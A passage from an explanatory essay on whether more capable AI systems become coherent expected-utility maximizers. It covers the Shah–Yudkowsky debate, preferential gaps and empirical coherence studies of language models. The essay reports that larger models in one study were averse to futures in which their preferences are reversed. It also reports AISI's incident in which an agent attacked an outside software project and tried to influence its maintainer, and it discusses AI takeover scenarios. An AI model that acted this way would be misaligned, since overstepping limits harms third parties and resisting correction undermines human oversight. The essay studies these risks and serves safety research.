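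The reply was that a more agentic system would do the task better, but a less agentic one can still do it very well. Selecting for very good performance therefore need not produce the dangerous kind of system. Chess supports this, since programs that consider only legal moves have long beaten every human, which shows that being far better than humans at something doesn't always require considering a wider range of plans.

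However, a chess program stays within the game because a programmer wrote down which moves are legal. Nobody can write such a list for setting up an international system to regulate AI. That job includes persuading ministers, and no clear line separates persuading people from misleading them, or misleading them from threatening them. In Shah's story, something the AI learned has to stop it from making threats.

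The computing power that search requires is one reason to expect a narrow range of actions, at least for a while. If the program considers 35 possible remarks as well as 35 moves at each turn, looking eight moves ahead takes about 2 × 70⁴ lines in the ideal case, or 48 million. That is 16 times as many as with moves alone, and nearly all of the extra lines are useless. A system may do better by ignoring them unless it has computing power to spare, so Shah could be right about the first very capable systems even if dxu is right about what happens in the limit.

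Shah said the world he had in mind looks more like Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's picture of many AI systems that each do bounded tasks, than like one superintelligence able to overpower everyone else. That picture is most plausible if buyers want bounded tasks done, and less plausible if they want a system that can take over a whole project and deal with whatever comes up, because such a system has to reason about things nobody listed for it.

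### How likely Shah and Byrnes thought disaster was

Byrnes separated two claims. The first is that nobody knows how to make sure an AGI ends up with a particular goal that people want. The second is that a poorly controlled process is, say, 99% likely to produce a goal incompatible with human life. He doubted that Yudkowsky had justified the second claim in the log. He thought a probability above 99% was a reasonable guess for at least some ways of building AGI, but that it depended on the details.

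Byrnes was willing to argue for a more than 50% chance that plain debate training would give an AI destructive motives, and said he might go as high as 80% or 90% before becoming unsure. He assumed an AI that learns from reward roughly as a brain does. The human brain's innate reward system gives people many social motives, including care for others and a wish to fit in. But it has no connection with some things, such as whether the pebbles on a sidewalk are an even or odd number of centimeters apart, and practically nobody cares about that unless it becomes useful for something else. Byrnes could see no reason why reward in the debate setup would make the AI like or dislike the idea of taking over the world, so the AI would be as indifferent to it as people are to the pebbles. Reward would, however, make the AI like some aspect of winning debates, and it could probably get more of that by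 taking over.

This is a serious problem for the argument from humans, because it offers another explanation of people's behavior. Shah asked in the log why scientists don't try to take over the world, and in the comments he observed again that the destructive version doesn't seem to arise in humans. If people refrain because they consider few plans, an AI that searches in the same way might refrain too. If they refrain because they care about one another, the AI would also need to care, and debate training would not obviously make it care. The blackmail in Madrid suggests that caring matters a good deal, since a human thought of it easily and most chess players would not do it even if they thought of it.

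Shah did not disagree much about the odds. He said a 50% chance of doom in his story seemed plausible, and that his own figure was perhaps 30%, though "very unstable". Elsewhere he mentioned a 5% risk, but only as an example of how large a risk humanity might shamefully accept. He insisted that he was not predicting a safe outcome, and gave his story more than a trivial probability because current knowledge did not rule it out. He thought Yudkowsky would call the story completely implausible, and he did not know what Yudkowsky knew that ruled it out.

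Shah and Byrnes also discussed the "capability window", the range in which an AI is strong enough to do what people need but not yet strong enough to destroy them. Byrnes had set this aside, supposing it was not part of Shah's objection, but Shah said it was. He said that anyone who ignores such windows and the limits on computing power may as well run AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over every computable way the world could be, and die immediately. In his newsletter draft, Shah had argued that several imperfect safety measures could widen the window by raising the level of intelligence at which the problem becomes fatal. For example, if an AI only states plans, a fatal plan has to be complicated enough that the people who carry it out don't see where it leads. Yudkowsky replied that this is no significant improvement if the plans are meant to be powerful enough to save the world.

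Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Even if enough scaling always ends in unrestricted search, Shah's account requires only that the useful feats come first. Human history gives no direct evidence about which would come first, because no human has performed those feats.

### Is strong coherence unnatural?

A later essay, *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, makes a bolder claim than Shah did. It concludes from the evidence on animals and deep learning that strong coherence may be unnatural for general intelligence. If so, developers should not expect it to appear by default as AI systems improve, and the merger of many drives into one utility function that Yudkowsky had imagined would be an exception that needs explaining.

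The animals add less to this case than their number suggests, because natural selection produced them all under tight limits on brain size and energy, and only humans design rockets. Evolution also produced no animal that travels on wheels, yet engineers find wheels easy to make. Even if humans show that general intelligence doesn't require strong coherence, one species that has had technology for a short time is too little evidence to settle whether general intelligence tends to resist it.

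Arbital's argument already allows for minds that start out with conflicting motives. To answer it, a defender of the essay has to explain why a much more capable agent would keep conflicts that waste its resources. One possible reason is that the agent endorses some of them, as Allais thought prudent people could. Another is that removing them would take more resources than they waste.

The point about deep learning is more relevant to AI because it concerns the process developers use, and researchers can check it by measuring whether trained systems become more coherent as they become more capable. Even if the systems don't, Byrnes's worry would remain, because an AI with dozens of conflicting drives could still have one that a takeover would satisfy. People also have conflicting drives, and they have started many wars.

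## Whether more capable agents are more coherent

If incoherence makes agents waste things they value, they should become more coherent as they get better at getting what they want. Humans are still quite incoherent, so the pressure toward coherence may be weak, slow, or limited to certain kinds of inconsistency. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued about which of these explanations is right, and since 2025 several groups have tested whether more capable language models are more coherent.

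### How strong the pressure is

Arbital's article listed processes that remove wasteful habits. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) treats these processes as a force toward coherence. She argues that this force changes what agents do, even though any behavior can be described as coherent.

In Grace's example, an AI assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership that offers less than the $5 one. By Shah's 2018 objection, an observer could still call this coherent, because the assistant might simply like accepting offers. Grace answers that this depends on what the assistant wants. If it wants its owner to have both a good membership and money, but weighs the two differently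 from one offer to the next, it is losing money by its own standards and has a reason to change. She expects it to settle on one steady price for morning classes, which is close to where it started, rather than start wanting odd sequences of purchases. It would then pursue its goals more effectively.

In the comments, Ngo objected that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to have a utility function inside it. He compared utility to the health points of a character in a game. One can prove theorems about health points, and they are clearly related to health, but an engineer who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would go badly wrong. The same difficulty affects the claim that humans are incoherent, because experimenters see choices and have to guess which conflicting preferences produced them.

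Shah replied that he accepted the argument for any agent that already cares about reasonably simple things, and had objected only to the idea that intelligence by itself makes an agent care about anything. He and Grace both thought that a force pulls agents with weak goals toward having stronger goals, but neither knew how strong that force was. Humans care about things, so the force should act on them. Grace noted that it has not made them coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, but added that computers have quickly done other things that took humans that long.

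Adam Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) gives reasons to think the force is often weak. Someone can use an agent's circular preferences to drain its money only if they know about those preferences, want to exploit them and are able to. People mostly take advantage of each other in other ways, such as lying, making threats or knowing more about the stock market. An AI's developers might therefore protect it better by teaching it finance than by removing its circular preferences. Company boards face harsh competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If three members rank three plans X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, one majority prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X.

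An agent might even have a reason to keep cyclic preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. A successor without the cycle might rank A above C and pay to swap C for A. The original agent prefers C to A, so it would see the successor as paying for a worse result.

The hospital administrator who put no consistent price on a life wasted money even though no one was exploiting the inconsistency. Bales grants that ordinary events can cause such losses, but he thinks they give an agent reason to fix only the inconsistencies that its circumstances expose. He concludes that AGI will probably come closer to expected utility maximization than it otherwise would, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a real danger. Such an AI could still be inconsistent in other situations, much as people are.

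### Inconsistencies that cost nothing

Some departures from expected utility may cause no loss, in which case no pressure would remove them. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued this about violations of completeness, the part of the ordering axiom that requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Suppose a woman can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent her preferences, because the egg with the dollar must have a higher utility than the egg alone, and the album's utility can't equal both.

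Someone could exploit a gap in her preferences to leave her a dollar poorer. She could swap the egg and dollar for the album, since she doesn't prefer what she has, and then swap the album for the egg alone. But her preferences don't require her to make both trades, and Thornley offers a rule against doing so: never choose an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and dollar, she refuses the egg alone. If her strict preferences aren't circular and she can foresee the offers, the rule never makes her act against a preference, and it prevents every loss of this kind.

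Thornley concluded that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility or else follow dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had cited, assumes that the agent's preferences are complete. Shah replied with a short proof that if an agent has a price for moving between any two possible worlds, and nobody can pump money out of it, then its preferences are not circular. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it does not show that the agent maximizes expected utility, and Shah agreed that it assumes completeness. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or had only left an assumption unstated.

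Bales suspects that the argument against gaps still works if the aim is to predict what an AI will do. He doesn't develop the point, but the example suggests a possible reason. Once the woman has taken the album, she still has the gap, but she refuses the bare egg, just as she would if she had preferred the album all along. Someone who saw only her choices could therefore fit a utility function to them.

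Bales describes another harmless violation, this one of the continuity axiom. An agent might pay a penny to remove a risk of some disaster, whether the risk is 10%, 0.01% or smaller still. This is strange, but the agent gets something it wants for its penny, so it suffers no sure loss.

People have many preferential gaps, for example between careers, so part of what makes them incoherent could persist in a much more capable mind. Such gaps might help with corrigibility. If an AI had a gap between finishing a task and being shut down, finding a slightly better way to finish would not give it a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley's argument allows for such an AI but doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one.

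### Consistency and wealth

If incoherence hurts people in practice, less consistent people should tend to end up with less. Choi, Kariv and colleagues tested this in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014) with 1,182 Dutch adults. Each person divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, knowing that only one account, picked at random with equal odds, would pay out. Points usually cost more in one account than in the other, and the prices changed each time.

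Choi and colleagues count a person as coherent if some utility function could produce all 25 of her choices. Suppose she has 100 tokens, and points cost one token in the first account and two in the second. She buys 20 points in the first and 40 in the second. Later the prices are reversed, and she buys 40 in the first and 20 in the second. Each time, she could have bought the other combination for 80 tokens, so she has apparently preferred each to the other. She has also wasted money, since on the first occasion she could have bought 40 and 30 points instead of 20 and 40. Her score is 0.8, the largest fraction of her budgets at which the contradiction disappears. A perfectly consistent person scores 1.

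People with more education and income were more consistent, as were younger people. Among those mainly responsible for their household's finances, a consistency score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. This estimate controls for income, education, occupation and family structure, and adding further controls changed it little.

Testing Yudkowsky's claim that people succeed where they are coherent requires a measure of coherence that doesn't depend on success, and this is one. The result fits his claim, although a general habit of taking care could make people both consistent and wealthy. The test also doesn't check independence, so a person could make the Allais choices and still score 1. So could someone who always bought equal numbers of points without thinking.

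In comparisons between species, the more capable agents seem to be less coherent. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, and suggests that a mind with more detailed preferences has more ways to contradict itself.

### Whether larger models have more consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. Here coherence means that a single utility function accounts for a model's stated choices. Models don't always answer the same question in the same way, so the researchers gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

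P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is worth 1 more than y on average and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options, while coin flips would produce them in 25%. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

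Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences would be reversed, as Yudkowsky's argument predicts. But the models were only answering questions, and Mazeika and colleagues do not take this result as evidence that current models actively resist being changed.

On one measure, though, larger models looked more like inconsistent humans. Their discounting of future money was closer to hyperbolic, meaning that the money's value falls steeply with delay at first and then more slowly. An agent that values a dollar in t months at 1/(1 + t) dollars prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 next month, yet prefers $1,500 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12. If it still discounts this way a year later, it will switch to the $1,000, and might pay to do so.

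A model can state a preference without having to act on it, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model saw 900 pairs of Quora-style questions and answered one from each pair. More capable models had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67. However, some models tended to pick an option because of its position on the page, which can create cycles without any conflict of values. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation fell to −0.43, which could easily be due to chance. For professional tasks, the correlation without those six models was only −0.25.

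Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because a choice that depends on an option's position is incoherent whatever its cause. They are right about the behavior, but if a model becomes more coherent because it pays attention to both options, that is poor evidence that its drives are merging into a single utility function.

A stronger challenge comes from Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, who argue that a utility function can fit a fixed list of choices without predicting new ones. They took 100 outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and made three worse and three better versions of each. Sixteen model configurations then compared all seven versions with 30 other statements. If a model is coherent in this sense, it should never choose an outcome less often after the outcome improves. On average, the models passed in 59.5% of cases, even though they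 picked the better of two versions 97.3% of the time when they saw both together. In the GPT-5.4 family, the largest model was not the most consistent:

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three, but it lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5-Hybrid, from 79.5% to 70.7%. The test is harsh because one small dip across seven versions counts as a failure, but it is also lenient because a model passes if it ignores the improvements and chooses every version equally often. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, and its choices barely changed from the worst versions to the best. The scores are therefore a doubtful guide to which models are most coherent, but they show that a good fit to one list of outcomes may not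 hold when the outcomes are slightly altered.

Consistent answers may also have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models and predicted, on average, 94.4% of held-out choices. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman then tried to use these preferences to get better work out of the models and found no reliable effect. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries changes with the setting in which the model is deployed. A model could thus look like an expected utility maximizer in each setting and still have no fixed scale of value across them.

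### Systematic and random errors

In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. He had one group of people rank animals, AI models, well-known humans and organizations by intelligence, and another group rank them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher on intelligence ranked lower on coherence. These rankings are only impressions, and people may notice more contradictions in a government than in an ant because they know more about what governments are trying to do.

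Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for something similar in models' mistakes. They ran each model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. They define incoherence as variance divided by total error. If the right answer is 10 and a model always outputs 14, its error is entirely bias and its incoherence is 0. If it outputs 8 half the time and 12 the other half, its incoherence is 1, although its answers are closer to 10.

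Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held even when comparing long and short attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers expect very capable AIs to fail more through something like industrial accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

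This supports Shah's doubt less than it may appear to, because a model can become more incoherent on this measure while its answers vary less. If its squared bias falls from 16 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 3, its incoherence rises from 20% to 75%. The tasks also had known right answers, so the experiments couldn't show whether a model's goals fit together. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers train a model on a badly specified objective, bias toward that objective will come to dominate as the model improves. That is close to Yudkowsky's concern about learning from biased raters.

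Random error may also be easier to remove than a wrong goal. Averaging several attempts cut variance in proportion to the number of attempts. An agent usually can't undo an action in the world and try again, but it can often draft many plans before carrying one out.

### An attack on an outside software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that AI agents had acted against real people and organizations during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet, and the testers had switched off some safety filters. AISI's technical paper, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge by attacking an outside software project and trying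 to influence its maintainer. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why the model did this. The technical paper, as Willison quotes it, leaves it uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people.

The attack need not violate any axiom. An agent that valued solving its challenge above everything else could choose it, and so could an agent with conflicting drives if the drive to solve the challenge happened to be strongest at the time. The model followed a plan through several steps toward one end when it created an account on the code-hosting site GitHub and then tried to persuade the maintainer. Its actions were coherent within that plan, but they are weak evidence about whether its choices across many tasks fit one scale of value.
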